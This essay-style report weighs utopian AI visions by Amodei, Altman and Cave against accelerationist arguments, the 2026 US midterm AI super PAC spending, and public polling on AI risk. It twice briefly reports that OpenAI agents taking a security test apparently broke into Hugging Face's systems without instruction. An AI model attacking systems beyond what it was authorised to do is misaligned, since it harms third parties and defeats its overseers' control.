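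He then asks what so many geniuses could not do. An air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and more intelligence may likewise add little if something else is scarce. The possible limits he lists are the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human institutions and the laws of physics. If a research project needs one year of thought and three years of experiments, thinking a hundred times faster cuts the total from four years to just over three. To achieve more, AI would have to run many projects at once or find ideas that make the experiments shorter.

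Amodei guesses that AI could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks talent limits the rate of these discoveries, because the same few researchers often make several of them, and because many came from small projects that nobody thought promising. Many also came late. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to make it a general tool for editing genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so scientists could pursue hundreds at once. He doubts that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have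 to wait for the results of others.

The CRISPR example only partly supports Amodei's argument. In 2005 researchers found the clue to the purpose of CRISPR sequences when they noticed that parts of them matched the DNA of viruses. They could make this comparison because other laboratories had by then sequenced many viruses. A genius in 1990 would have had very little to compare the sequences with. Missing data, one of the limits Amodei himself lists, probably caused some of the delay he attributes to a shortage of talent.

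In reply to people who expect clinical trials to hold everything up, Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. If half of the patients with some disease recover untreated, researchers need roughly 1,600 patients in each group to show reliably that a drug raises this to 55 percent, but only about 40 in each group if the drug raises it to 80 percent. Better drugs would therefore need much smaller trials to show that they work, but trials also look for harm. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. Drugs against ageing are harder still to test, and he concedes in a note that science might double the human lifespan within the decade without anyone knowing it yet.

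### From curing disease to organising an economy

| Field | What Amodei hopes for within five to ten years | What he thinks stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infections, 95 percent less cancer, lifespans of about 150 years | Experiments, data, trials |
| Mental health | Cures or prevention for most mental illness, and better everyday experience | The same, and conditions that lie in the brain's structure |
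| Poverty | As a dream scenario, economic growth of 20 percent a year in poor countries | Corruption, weak institutions, people who refuse the technology |
| Peace and government | A lasting lead for democracies, fairer courts, better public services | Propaganda and surveillance, which AI also improves |
| Work and meaning | Lives built on relationships and chosen projects, in a new kind of economy | Nobody has worked out how that economy would run |

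Amodei's confidence decreases down the table. Unlike a virus, a dictator can use AI to fight back, and Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy by itself.

The growth figure in the middle of the table is ambitious. Amodei gives income per person as about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Growth of 20 percent a year, about twice China's pace in its best decades, would raise the African figure to about $12,400 in ten years, close to China's present level. Reaching the current American level would take another ten years at the same rate.

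He proposes to achieve peace through an "entente", a coalition of democracies that secures the supply of chips, develops AI quickly and keeps the most advanced equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that join. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The comparison is less encouraging than he seems to intend, because countries that accept a powerful technology can use it against the wishes of whoever supplied it. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States.

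Amodei is least certain about the economy. He expects people to stay useful for some time, because an AI that does 90 percent of a job makes the person who does the other 10 percent more productive. Eventually, he thinks, AI will be so capable and cheap that this no longer holds. A universal basic income might then be a small part of the answer, and AI systems might even distribute resources according to some judgment derived from human values. He suspects that nobody has yet envisioned the right arrangement well. This is a problem for a hopeful essay, because if people need a picture of a good future in order to reach it, they need one most where nobody has it, and less for goals such as curing cancer that most people already want.

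### Altman's gentle singularity

The "singularity" is the point at which machines begin to improve themselves so quickly that nobody can foresee the results. Altman wrote in his much shorter essay that this process had already begun, but that people would find it surprisingly easy to live through. He expected 2026 to bring systems that could work out new insights and 2027 to bring robots that could do tasks in the real world. He wrote that by the 2030s intelligence and energy would be wildly abundant, and people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

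The newsletter post *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes his mechanism as several feedback loops that run at once. AI speeds up research, which produces better AI and robots, which build the infrastructure for still more AI. How far this goes depends on the limits Amodei listed. If a million robots can build another million in a year, and the total keeps doubling every year, there will be about a billion after ten years. If shortages of copper or electricity stretch each doubling to two years, there will be 32 million.

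Altman also imagined fitting a decade of research into a year, or into a month. Amodei expects biology to advance by a decade in a year. A decade in a month, or 120 years in a year, is twelve times as fast and exceeds the pace Amodei called very unlikely. The two executives had similar technology and wrote eight months apart. Altman did not explain how experiments would keep up.

He devotes only a few sentences to risk. He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects the world to become rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before. For safety, he proposes first solving the alignment problem, by which he means robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. He would then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without too much of it in the hands of any person, company or country.

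This is a sensible order, but most of the difficulty is in the first step, and Altman doesn't say how anyone would take it or what should happen if superintelligence arrives before then. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for writing the essay but complained that it tried to persuade people that everything would be fine, when "very clearly the default" was the opposite. Altman was franker in an earlier post, where he wrote of "successfully navigating massive risks". The economist Basu quotes that post in *Why artificial general intelligence poses structural risks to society* and praises it as unusually sceptical for a tech optimist. Someone who read only the 2025 essay would get a calmer impression of Altman's views.

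"The Gentle Singularity" (2025), an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ends with the wish that the world would pass "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" through superintelligence. In July 2026 OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month Fortune (2026) quoted Altman as saying that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence.

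### Cave's utopianism of humility and hope

Cave is the academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. His essay appeared on the DeepMind Institute, a site where researchers at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, publish ideas about a world with AGI. The site carries a notice that its pieces reflect their authors' thinking and are not Google's official view.

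Cave argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia. If AGI is going to transform society, people have to decide which transformations they want. He concludes from the turmoil of the twentieth century that people should keep utopian thinking but make it pragmatic, with humility as well as hope. He is interested in how AGI could help establish the conditions for human flourishing, a smaller ambition than designing the flourishing society itself.

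Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for humility in more detail. From Plato's *Republic* onwards, writers have designed ideal societies that look dystopian today, though each generation was sure it had got it right. The utopia that seems best now would probably look just as bad to wiser people later. Forethought therefore proposes "viatopia", a condition of society from which people can go on to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. The idea is close to the "positive intermediate state" raised in the 2015 LessWrong discussion of existential hope.

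Tanzania shows why people also need humility in how they carry out a vision. In 1967 President Julius Nyerere set out a plan for rural people to live together in villages and farm in common, so that the state could bring them schools, clinics and clean water. At first he insisted that joining be voluntary, and few people joined. From 1973 the government made the move compulsory, and officials relocated at least five million people within about three years, sometimes burning their old houses. Food production fell, and the country had to import large amounts of grain. The farmers knew things about their soil and rainfall that the planners did not, and their refusal to move reflected that knowledge. A pragmatic utopian would have tried to find out why they refused.

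Cave's earlier research helps explain why even gentle visions need this caution. In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, he and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fiction and non-fiction works about intelligent machines and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Loss of one's identity |
| Freedom from work | Becoming unnecessary |
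| Satisfaction of every desire | People no longer needing one another |
| Power over others | Machines turning on their owners |

In each pair, the same development can produce the hope or the fear, and much depends on who is in control. The viewer who found the Foresight Institute's film about an AI auditor lonely moved from the hope to the fear in the third row, though the technology was the same.

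In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, published in Prospect, Sasha Mudd describes people with two kinds of moral imagination, who struggle to understand each other. The first group thinks a catastrophe may be a passage to something greater, so the worst mistake is to go too slowly. The second group, whose outlook formed after the disasters of the twentieth century, distrusts magnificent visions. Mudd borrows the philosopher Günther Anders's idea of a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. She points out that people can picture a pandemic's hospitals and morgues but have no picture of "loss of control over superintelligence", whereas Silicon Valley imagines the rewards in rich detail. The Foresight Institute believes the reverse, that the dangers are easier to picture than good futures. Both may be right about different people, since the public has seen *The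 Terminator* and the people who decide how fast to build AI have read about abundance.

### How the two executives measure up to Cave

Both executives are hopeful, but Amodei also writes that everything in his essay could easily be wrong and calls it a starting prompt for a group of real experts. He says nobody will know what works in the future economy without a great deal of experiment, which fits the pragmatism Cave wants.

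Amodei is less humble about values. He admits that some people may not want the world he describes, but calls it "blindingly obvious", as if many different attempts to picture a good world would end up in roughly the same place. He supports this with Iain Banks's Culture novels, whose values he considers a winning strategy because each follows from small intuitions about fairness and autonomy that are hard to dispute. Vitalik Buterin thinks the humans in the Culture live as pets. If two enthusiasts for technology can disagree this much about the Culture, the destination is not obvious. Amodei also hopes for an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently on top, which has the finality that Forethought warns against. In 1991 the victorious democracies advised Russia on a rapid change to a market economy, and the collapse that followed did much to discredit liberal reform there.

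Amodei worries about an "opt-out problem", in which people reject AI-made medicine and other benefits and fall behind. He thinks coercion would be wrong, so he would not have done what Tanzania did. But he treats refusal mainly as a misunderstanding that better scientific education can correct, and he expects it to fade. Some refusal surely is a misunderstanding, as when a patient turns down a safe vaccine because of a rumour. But a town that doesn't want an AI system advising its courts may have noticed something the system's designers missed.

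Altman does less to meet the central demand, that people decide which transformations they want. He calls for the world to start a conversation soon about the broad limits within which people could use AI and about how to define collective wishes. But he opens by saying that humanity is "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole from which nothing returns. If so, people can still discuss how to live with superintelligence, but it is too late to discuss whether to build it.

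### The advertisement objection

Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes many of Altman's statements as closer to "hustles" or "pitches" than to serious thinking about the future. It puts the readership of his essay at nearly 600,000 and summarises its thesis as AI being all upside. That summary is a little unfair, since Altman mentions lost jobs, misaligned systems and concentrated power. Zeff's *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year* (TechCrunch, 2025) notes that Altman's essays often hint at what OpenAI will work on next. When he predicts systems that produce new insights, he may be describing a product in development. Such a prediction is much more useful to an investor than to a citizen who wants to know what the future ought to be like.

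The broader objection concerns trust. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that today's tech "prophets" promote the idea that godlike AI is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. If superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, the only question left is who should build it, and each company can answer that it should. Altman's event horizon fits this description, as does Amodei's belief that market forces will deliver AI in any case. Amodei had complained of executives who sound like prophets, but in a later essay on AI's dangers he too called the transition "both turbulent and inevitable", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

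Some critics extend the charge to warnings. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has set the terms of the whole debate, and that both boosters and doomers advertise the technology's awesome power. Quartz read Amodei's essay on the dangers of AI as partly a positioning statement. Such warnings could help sell AI products, because buyers may assume that a system powerful enough to end the world would also be very good at ordinary office work.

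Defenders reply that critics are guessing at motives. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the common claim that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position, and sees him as someone close to the research who feels obliged to describe what is coming. She notes that he takes opposing arguments seriously and admits where he could be wrong. He does the same in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and he asked outsiders such as the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the biologist Kevin Esvelt to review drafts. This candor and outside review improve the essay, but it could still be an advertisement as well. Admitting a fault can make an advertisement more convincing, as in Volkswagen's 1960 "Lemon" ad, which described a car its inspectors had rejected.

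*Positive visions for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complicates the objection that such visions are simply marketing. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis used to describe the company's mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. The post argues that such talk became rarer as DeepMind was absorbed into Google's parent company and OpenAI turned to profit and products, and that people working on policy avoided the wilder benefits so as not to look strange. Commercial pressure should have produced more utopian visions if they were simply good marketing.

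As with the XPRIZE films, a company's motives don't prove that the content is wrong. They do affect what an author leaves out, and the objection is strongest there. Amodei writes at length about what millions of artificial geniuses could do, but very little about who would own them, or how a country could take control away from a company that had misused them. Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas, who like Cave published on the DeepMind Institute site, evaluate eleven policies for handling the economic disruption. Google has a commercial interest there too, but readers can compare the policies with one another, which they can't do with a single appealing future.

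The broader objection, which treats warnings about AI as advertising too, has its own weakness. If it were right, nothing a company publishes could count in its favour, and its critics could learn nothing from what it says. A more useful test is how much the company gives up. It gives up almost nothing by publishing an essay, whether or not it believes the contents. Letting outside inspectors into its laboratories, or delaying a product while a rival releases one, is expensive, and a company that was only posing would be much less likely to do either.

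### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Amodei has moved somewhat towards statements that could work against his own interests. In a 38-page essay of January 2026, which Axios described as a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he doubted whether social and political systems were mature enough for the power they were about to receive. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared governments to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

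His 2024 essay had also described slow institutions, but mostly as delaying good things. Bureaucracy held up clinical trials, and he imagined new jurisdictions with less of it. In the Treebeard comparison, the same slowness leaves people unprotected. The two views are consistent, because a regulator can be too slow both to approve a cure and to notice a danger. But readers might conclude from the first essay that governments should get out of the way, and from the second that they need to catch up.

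In September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which, according to the news agency ANI, set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Altman said he agreed about the pace and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Two years earlier, Amodei had wanted a coalition of democracies to scale up quickly and block its adversaries. The two positions are compatible if the coalition's lead is long enough. A two-year lead would let it spend a year on safety and still be ahead, but if the lead were only three months, any real slowdown would need the adversaries to agree.

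If AI brings the benefits Amodei describes, slowing down would also mean many preventable deaths. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose powerful AI would eventually prevent 40 million of those deaths a year, so that a one-year delay would lead to 40 million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than half a percentage point. Counting future generations lowers that threshold much further. Amodei could therefore accept everything in the 2024 essay and still call for a slower pace, if he thinks the danger is large and the extra time would reduce it. Someone who expects the same benefits but puts the danger close to zero could conclude that any delay would only lead to more deaths.

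The sequence rules out one crude form of the complacency objection, that nobody can describe a splendid future in detail and stay alert to the danger. It is very weak evidence about the rest of the objection. Amodei worried about the risks for years before he wrote about the benefits, so he was never likely to become complacent. AI also improved enormously between the two essays, which may be what moved him. Altman gave the risks a few sentences in 2025 but agreed with Amodei about the pace in 2026, so even the difference between a careful essay and a soothing one did not predict what the two men did next.

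The objection is mainly about readers, who may finish in half an hour with the impression that clever people have cancer under control, whereas an author who spends weeks on a future thinks about what could prevent it. To compare the effects of hopeful and frightening pictures, a researcher would do better to use Amodei's 2024 essay and his January essay on the dangers than the film about the auditor and *Writing Doom*, because the same person wrote both essays about the same technology.

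## Accelerationists and the political use of hopeful AI futures

Dario Amodei thinks AI could do enormous good but wants companies to build it more slowly. Accelerationists share his hopes and conclude that governments should not interfere with AI development. The best-known statement of their view is Marc Andreessen's essay *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), published on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm he runs with Ben Horowitz. The firm holds stakes in many AI companies.

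### Why delay might cost lives

Andreessen argues that societies "grow or die". He names three sources of growth, which are population, natural resources and technology, and argues that only technology can keep growth going because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited. He says markets spread the gains, citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep about 2 percent of the value they create and the public gets the rest. He calls AI a universal problem solver that could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls the deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

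The historical half of this argument is hard to dispute. Around 1800, roughly four in ten children died before age five, compared with fewer than one in 25 today. Most of the change came from vaccines, clean water, better food and the wealth to pay for them.

Excessive caution has killed people too. Andreessen's example is nuclear power, which he thinks Americans should have built on a huge scale in the 1970s. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's closure of its nuclear plants was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution as coal plants replaced much of the lost power. Few people could identify any of these victims, though a reactor meltdown is easy to imagine. Officials have more to fear from allowing a disaster than from blocking something beneficial, but accelerationists are right to count the harm from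 both.

The first two names on Andreessen's list of "patron saints" are pseudonymous Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. Both were leading advocates of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that formed in 2022. Its name parodies effective altruism, a movement that includes many people who worry about AI. In December 2023 Forbes identified @BasedBeffJezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had left Google to found a company that designs AI chips.

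The founders of e/acc based their case partly on physics, arguing that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use more energy, that life and markets are products of this tendency, and that people should help it along. This is a weak reason to act, since tumours also capture energy and grow. Their argument about power is better. If governments license only a few companies to build advanced AI, they and those companies could dominate everyone else, whereas many competing developers might keep one another in check. Vitalik Buterin shares this worry, and he adapted the movement's abbreviation to name his own more selective program, d/acc.

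Andreessen denies being a utopian and names Thomas More's *Utopia* among his enemies. He also wants to raise everyone's energy use to the American level and then multiply it by a thousand, and he thinks the world's population could easily reach 50 billion. Meyer (2023) rejected the denial in the headline *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

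### From a possible future to a harmful limit

Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* points out that a reader can agree with the manifesto in broad terms and still object to its details. The most important detail for AI is the inference from "a good future is possible" to "limits on AI do harm". To draw that inference, Andreessen must also assume that a limit would leave the chance of reaching the good future more or less unchanged.

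Suppose the good future is worth 100 and has a 50 percent chance of arriving, so its expected value is 50. A year's delay reduces its value to 99. If the delay changes nothing else, the expected value falls to 49.5, and Andreessen is right to object. If researchers use the year to raise the chance to 55 percent, the expected value rises to about 54. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the extra time would achieve, as with Amodei's call for a slower pace.

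The manifesto contains no estimate of the danger. Andreessen mentions "existential risk" only as one of the names for what he considers a sixty-year campaign to demoralize society. Four months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had argued that fear of a murderous AI is a category error, because AI is code that people write and run, without the drives that evolution gave to living things. If that is right, the chance of catastrophe is close to zero and the manifesto's conclusion follows.

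But a system can do damage without having any drives. The OpenAI agents that probably broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a security test, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. The break-in was far less serious than extinction, but it makes it harder to assume that AI will do only what people ask.

Andreessen also treats every limit on AI as a delay to all of AI's benefits. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, most of them in Europe and few in the United States. The agency has also kept useful drugs from patients for years, so its caution has both prevented and caused deaths. New York's RAISE Act requires the largest AI developers to publish safety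 plans and report serious incidents to the state. It would probably have little effect on a hospital that uses AI to read lung scans.

Accelerationists have a good objection to some limits on AI that doesn't depend on hopes for the future. Large companies may welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay for twenty extra lawyers, but the same expense would bankrupt a start-up with thirty employees. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets its regulators to serve its own interests. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture in September 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small firms, as New York did.

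### Money for and against limits

In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and its allies launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation of AI and a single national law that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. The table's information on spending and results in the November 2026 elections comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its information on donors comes from that article, Stan's (2026) *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* and Sledge's (2026) *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

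| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million | Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave millions to an allied nonprofit on condition that it not spend them on elections |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

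A public tracker that Stan cites shows a lower total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, so the networks' totals probably include spending that the tracker left out. NOTUS (2026) reported that Leading the Future's network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone.

The network has an arm for each party and a nonprofit, Build American AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the nonprofit can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors. In November 2025, Build American AI announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI law. The network's advertisements for candidates were often about other subjects. The Texas Tribune (2026) described several that never mention AI, including one for a congressional candidate named Gober. The network's strategists presumably did not think that promising a bright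 AI future would win votes.

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and supported limits on AI. OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's part in the race, and he withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. In October his colleague Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

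By then both networks had mostly stopped taking risks. Sledge's analysis of federal records found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The largest exception was the $4.8 million that two committees linked to Leading the Future spent to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

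Leading the Future's 41 winners are weak evidence of its influence, because it favoured safe seats whose candidates would mostly have won anyway. Graham's defeat is equally weak evidence that optimism about AI repels voters, because Democrats did well almost everywhere, including in places where no AI money was involved. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's total contributions at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, so the pair also lost with candidates who had little to do with AI. The election was a test of the industry's money and reputation, but it provides little evidence about how voters respond to hopeful pictures of AI, because the industry so often left them out of its campaigns.

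The money may still matter in Congress. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that any AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 opponents can block one. But the network also spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, intends to spend again in 2028.

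### Trump's promise

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the election, Trump combined a hopeful prediction about AI with a policy promise. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reported that he said, in a single sentence, that AI would matter more than the industrial revolution and that he would never "stifle" its growth. He was presenting America.gov, a chatbot that helps people use government services, at an event where officials celebrated a "Golden Age".

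The industrial revolution is an awkward precedent for him, because governments limited it while it was happening. Parliament cut children's hours in the cotton mills, and the British textile industry kept growing. In the United States, boiler explosions had killed about 2,500 people on steamboats by the late 1840s. After Congress passed a strict inspection law in 1852, deaths fell and steamboats continued to operate.

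Trump's opposition to limits doesn't depend on the Golden Age. He had dismissed the industry's warnings as a hoax two weeks earlier, and he described AI as a race with China in which there is no second place. Someone who believes that would refuse to slow down even if he expected only modest benefits from AI. Trump did accept some checks as long as the companies ran them. Later the same day, he and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews, according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

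### Musk's video and the Politico poll

On 20 September Elon Musk posted a short video in which robots work beside people, vehicles fly between cities and humanity settles other planets. He wrote that this was the future "we shall bring into being". In a column for RedState (2026), Donald Kendal, who works at the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank best known for disputing climate science, contrasted the video with *The Terminator*, *Black Mirror* and a Politico poll in which nearly two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. He asked when popular culture had last invited people to imagine that technology might make the future better.

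Public First, a London research firm (not the super PAC of that name), ran the poll online with 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the figures.

| Answer | All | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
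| Continue development | 31% | 40% | 28% |

The headline figure combines the first three answers, which may cover very different fears, since one person might call a 1 percent chance "moderate" and another might mean 30 percent. The question about a pause is more informative. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report on the poll, fewer than a third of the sample wanted development to continue on the grounds that advanced AI could bring significant benefits. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which Public Citizen cites, only 5 percent of American adults wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for limits, but its wording would have to be very slanted to produce so low a figure if many Americans were accelerationists.

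CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on the network's September 2026 poll, in which Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, worried about jobs, and wanted development to slow down but not stop. These views are coherent together, and the respondents didn't go from hope to opposing a slowdown, as Andreessen and Trump both do.

Kendal is more careful than either of them. He has written for years about AI's threat to privacy and liberty, and in the column he says that vigilance and optimism can coexist. He doesn't explicitly argue against a pause. But the dangers he names are surveillance and coercion by governments and companies, while the poll was about the destruction of humanity. He responds to that fear by describing early cancer detection, automated factories and patient tutors, but these benefits don't address whether AI is safe. Musk had endorsed a slower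 pace about a week before he posted the video, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two.

Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) draws a harder conclusion from the same poll, comparing the public's fear of AI to the Salem witch trials and praising Trump for calling it a hoax. Fear of AI is also becoming more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45 percent. If the gap widens, people may start to treat a hopeful picture of AI as a sign of its maker's party.

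### Whether anyone has co-opted existential hope

A hopeful picture of the future is co-opted when it is used by people whose aims differ from those of its makers. The Foresight Institute's Existential Hope program would be co-opted if someone used its film, scenarios or name to argue against limits on AI. Similar language isn't enough to show this, because two people can independently describe a green and pleasant world.

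Kendal and Andreessen often sound like the Existential Hope program and the Future of Life Institute. Kendal complains about *Black Mirror*, as the program did when it announced its meme prize, and admires *Star Trek*, as the institute does. Andreessen ends his manifesto with the physicist David Deutsch's remark that people have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open. Existential Hope similarly tells its readers that great outcomes are possible if people act. But neither Andreessen nor Kendal mentions the program, and Polak was already complaining about dystopian fiction in the 1950s, so the similarities come from a common stock of ideas.

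The connection through guests is closer but still indirect. Peter Diamandis appeared on the program's podcast in June 2026, while he was running a film prize meant to make the public less afraid of AI. Horowitz, one of the prize's backers, also gave $25 million to Leading the Future. But the program has also interviewed Stuart Russell, who has warned for years about losing control of AI, so its choice of guests doesn't show that it is accelerationist.

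The program's funding and its own statements suggest it is not accelerationist. Its partner and funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on AI. The program's course includes a lecture on existential risk, a term Andreessen lists among his enemies' slogans. Limits on AI are also central to one of its AI Pathways reports.

There is no known case of anyone using the Foresight Institute program's pictures of the future to oppose limits on AI. The program's obscurity may have protected it as much as its principles. Musk, with more than 200 million followers, had no need to borrow one of its films. Accelerationists have instead taken over the genre of cheerful films about AI. By late 2026, an American who saw one had good reason to wonder whether a super PAC had paid for it, and that suspicion also affects people who make honest films.

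Some of the program's work would be easier to misuse than the rest. Its film about an AI auditor is set after AI has gone well, so an advertiser could show the auditor's morning and then tell viewers not to let regulators take that future away from them. This would not work with the Tool AI report, because limits bring about the future it describes. Makers who fear such misuse can protect their work by writing the safeguards into the plot, for example by showing a colleague who refuses to certify a system and a company that has to withdraw it.

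### Suspicion from the other side

An accelerationist could instead accuse the program of making groups that want to restrict AI look friendlier. The evidence for this is better than the evidence for co-optation. The Future of Life Institute has provided the program with judges, lecturers and the recent grant, and its head, Anthony Aguirre, contributed to the Tool AI report.

The futures chosen for AI Pathways add to the suspicion. Both reports describe neglected alternatives to a race for AGI. The program didn't commission a detailed account of fast AI development that ends well, though that would also have filled a gap, since both endings of *AI 2027* were grim. The closest is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which came from an AI company.

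However, Duettmann began collecting hopeful material in 2018, long before the grant, and much of what the program publishes concerns ageing, fertility and other subjects on which the funder has no campaign. The d/acc report also expresses the distrust of central authority that many accelerationists feel. The funder probably influences which futures the program picks more than what it says about them. The program could easily address the suspicion by naming its funders in the newsletter's introduction, which currently omits them, and by paying a convinced accelerationist to write a third pathway.

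### Hope and doom as one story

Some scholars think the two camps share more than their quarrel suggests. The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork, online and in person, among transhumanists, who want technology to lift people beyond their biological limits, and among groups that expect a superintelligence. In *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019), she described hope and despair as moods that arise from the same expected future. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books on robotics retell the apocalypses of Jewish and Christian tradition, in which a corrupt world ends and the faithful enter a perfect one in new bodies. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They traced both enthusiasts and doomsayers to one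 family of ideologies and argued that it serves to justify the race to build AGI.

In Polak's eschatological images, believers wait for God to bring the new world. If superintelligence takes God's place, citizens can only ask whether it will save or destroy them. They are unlikely to ask about the novelist Ken Liu's example of customer service workers whose managers had already reduced their job to a script.

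There is good evidence for a shared story about AI. Within about a week, Musk both warned of AI's danger and promoted the paradise it could bring. Ben McAdams, a Democrat who won a House seat in Utah with Leading the Future's support, said that AI could cure cancer and could also "destroy our kids". NDTV Profit describes both super PAC networks as unabashed promoters of AI.

But people who tell the same story can still want opposite laws, and a law requiring companies to report accidents has effects regardless of what its supporters believe about the end of the world. Nor does the story's resemblance to religion show that the danger is imaginary. Leo Szilard had read about atomic bombs in an H. G. Wells novel before he thought of the chain reaction, and such bombs were later built. The public seems less cynical than the critics about motives. About half of the people in the Politico poll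 thought AI executives sincerely believed their own warnings, while 26 percent considered the warnings marketing. The critique is most useful for checking whether the people in a particular picture of the future do anything except wait. Buterin's air filters and nasal vaccines easily pass that test, while Musk's video, as Kendal describes it, does not.

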